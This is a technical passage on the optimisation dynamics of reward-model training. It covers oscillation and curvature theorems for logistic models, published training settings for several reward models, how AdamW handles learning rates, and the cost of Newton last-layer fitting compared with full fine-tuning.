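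| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Curvature across the valley | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 1.96 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.64 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.46 | −2.00 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3.33 | −0.14 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

The swings in $y$ grow, and larger swings push $x$ forward faster. This movement flattens the valley until the swings die out.

For separable classification, the maximum-margin direction corresponds to $x$. The theorem predicts an unstable phase in which the curvature falls exponentially, followed by a stable phase in which it falls at least as fast as $1/t$, up to a constant. The step must be long enough to cause oscillations but short enough to keep them within a tube around the maximum-margin line. Tarmoun and colleagues verify the remaining conditions only for symmetric data. In the binary case, this means every comparison must have a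 partner with the same feature difference along the maximum-margin direction and the opposite difference in every other direction, which is true of no real preference dataset.

They also find that long steps can leave weight on irrelevant features if the comparisons with the smallest margin don't involve every direction in feature space. Later steps never fully remove this weight, and it can't be detected from the loss.

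These theorems are proved for logistic models with fixed features and separable data, not for language models trained as reward models, where the features change along with the weights. The inequality that Kale and colleagues rely on fails even in the two-layer example, where the largest curvature is about 19 times the loss after a single recorded win with $a=b$ and a gap of 10. Tarmoun and colleagues leave deep networks as an open problem.

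### Published training settings

In practice, neural reward models are built in simple ways. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) describes one built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. *OR Else* (2026) freezes the language model and uses the comparisons to train only a small network on top of it.

| | *Nemotron-Cascade* | NormBT experiments | *OR Else* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72 billion parameters | 2 and 3 billion | 1 billion, frozen |
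| Output layer | linear | linear | one hidden layer of 512 units |
| Comparisons | 82,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD, momentum 0.9 | AdamW |
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-6}$ | tuned by grid search | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Batch size | 256 | 256 | 8 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Number of updates | about 320 | about 310 | 3,000 |

The learning rate is the step length before AdamW rescales it. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so multiplying the loss by a constant hardly changes the update. A curvature bound for the loss therefore doesn't translate into a learning rate for AdamW, and developers choose one by trial and error.

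A run of 320 updates is also far too short for a theory about the limit of long training to apply. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per update, so no weight in the *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model can move by much more than 0.0006 in total. If the gradient of the gap barely changes over that distance, the reward is nearly linear in the weights and the convex theory holds approximately. This could help explain why training is stable without a guarantee, but it is a conjecture.

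Wang and colleagues report that training for more than one epoch gave worse results, but they give no figures. Rewards that keep growing after the model has fitted the labels could explain this, but so could ordinary overfitting to noisy labels. In their comparison of language models, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.98 percent with 7 billion parameters to 95.15 percent with 72 billion. A 72-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 15 million preferences did better early on but finished at 94.08 percent, so the starting point affected the early speed of training more than the final result.

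The scale and zero point of the rewards matter less in this pipeline than in some others. For each prompt, the reinforcement learning step samples eight responses, subtracts the mean of their rewards from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels any constant or factor common to all the rewards for a prompt. The scale still affects the penalty for mixing other languages into a response to an English prompt. Such a response gets the lowest reward in the batch minus 10, so the penalty's relative weight depends on how far apart the other rewards lie.

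Published measurements of the Hessian during reward-model training are hard to find, as are language-model reward models trained with a second-order optimiser, though some may exist. Xie and colleagues measured gradient norms. Agarwal and colleagues reported curvatures for DPO, but with respect to the scaled gap, so these leave out both the network part and the length of $\nabla\Delta$.

### Newton's method on the last layer against full fine-tuning

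The guarantees do hold for a linear layer on frozen features, and fitting one takes little compute. An example is a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, where each prompt and response together have 500 tokens, and a language model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 features. A forward pass takes about one multiplication per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about twice as many.

| | Newton fit of the final layer | One epoch of full fine-tuning |
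|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in the network | $8\times10^{17}$, once | $2.4\times10^{18}$ |
| Multiplications for six Newton steps | $10^{13}$ | – |
| Entries in the exact Hessian | 17 million | $6.4\times10^{19}$ |

Computing the features takes about a third of the work of one epoch of fine-tuning, and the six Newton steps add almost nothing. Replacing the Hessian with its fixed upper bound would save only part of the $10^{13}$ operations in those steps. The exact Hessian of the whole network would fill about 256 exabytes at four bytes per entry. Multiplying it by a vector doesn't require storing it and takes only a few times as much work as computing a gradient. Such products are enough to estimate the largest curvature, but one approximate Newton step would need many of them.

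A single hidden layer is enough to lose these advantages. The reward model in *OR Else* has about a million trainable parameters, so the exact Hessian of its loss has about 1.1 trillion entries. The loss is also no longer convex.

Frozen features also limit what the reward model can learn. If the language model represents a correct program and a flawed one identically, no final layer can score them differently, even if Newton's method converges. Full fine-tuning can change the representations, which is a good reason to use it despite its lack of guarantees. One can combine the two approaches by fine-tuning the whole network and then refitting the final layer with damped Newton steps. The refit cannot raise the loss on the comparisons it uses. If the fine-tuned features separate the training data, the refit also needs a ridge penalty or fresh comparisons with conflicting labels.
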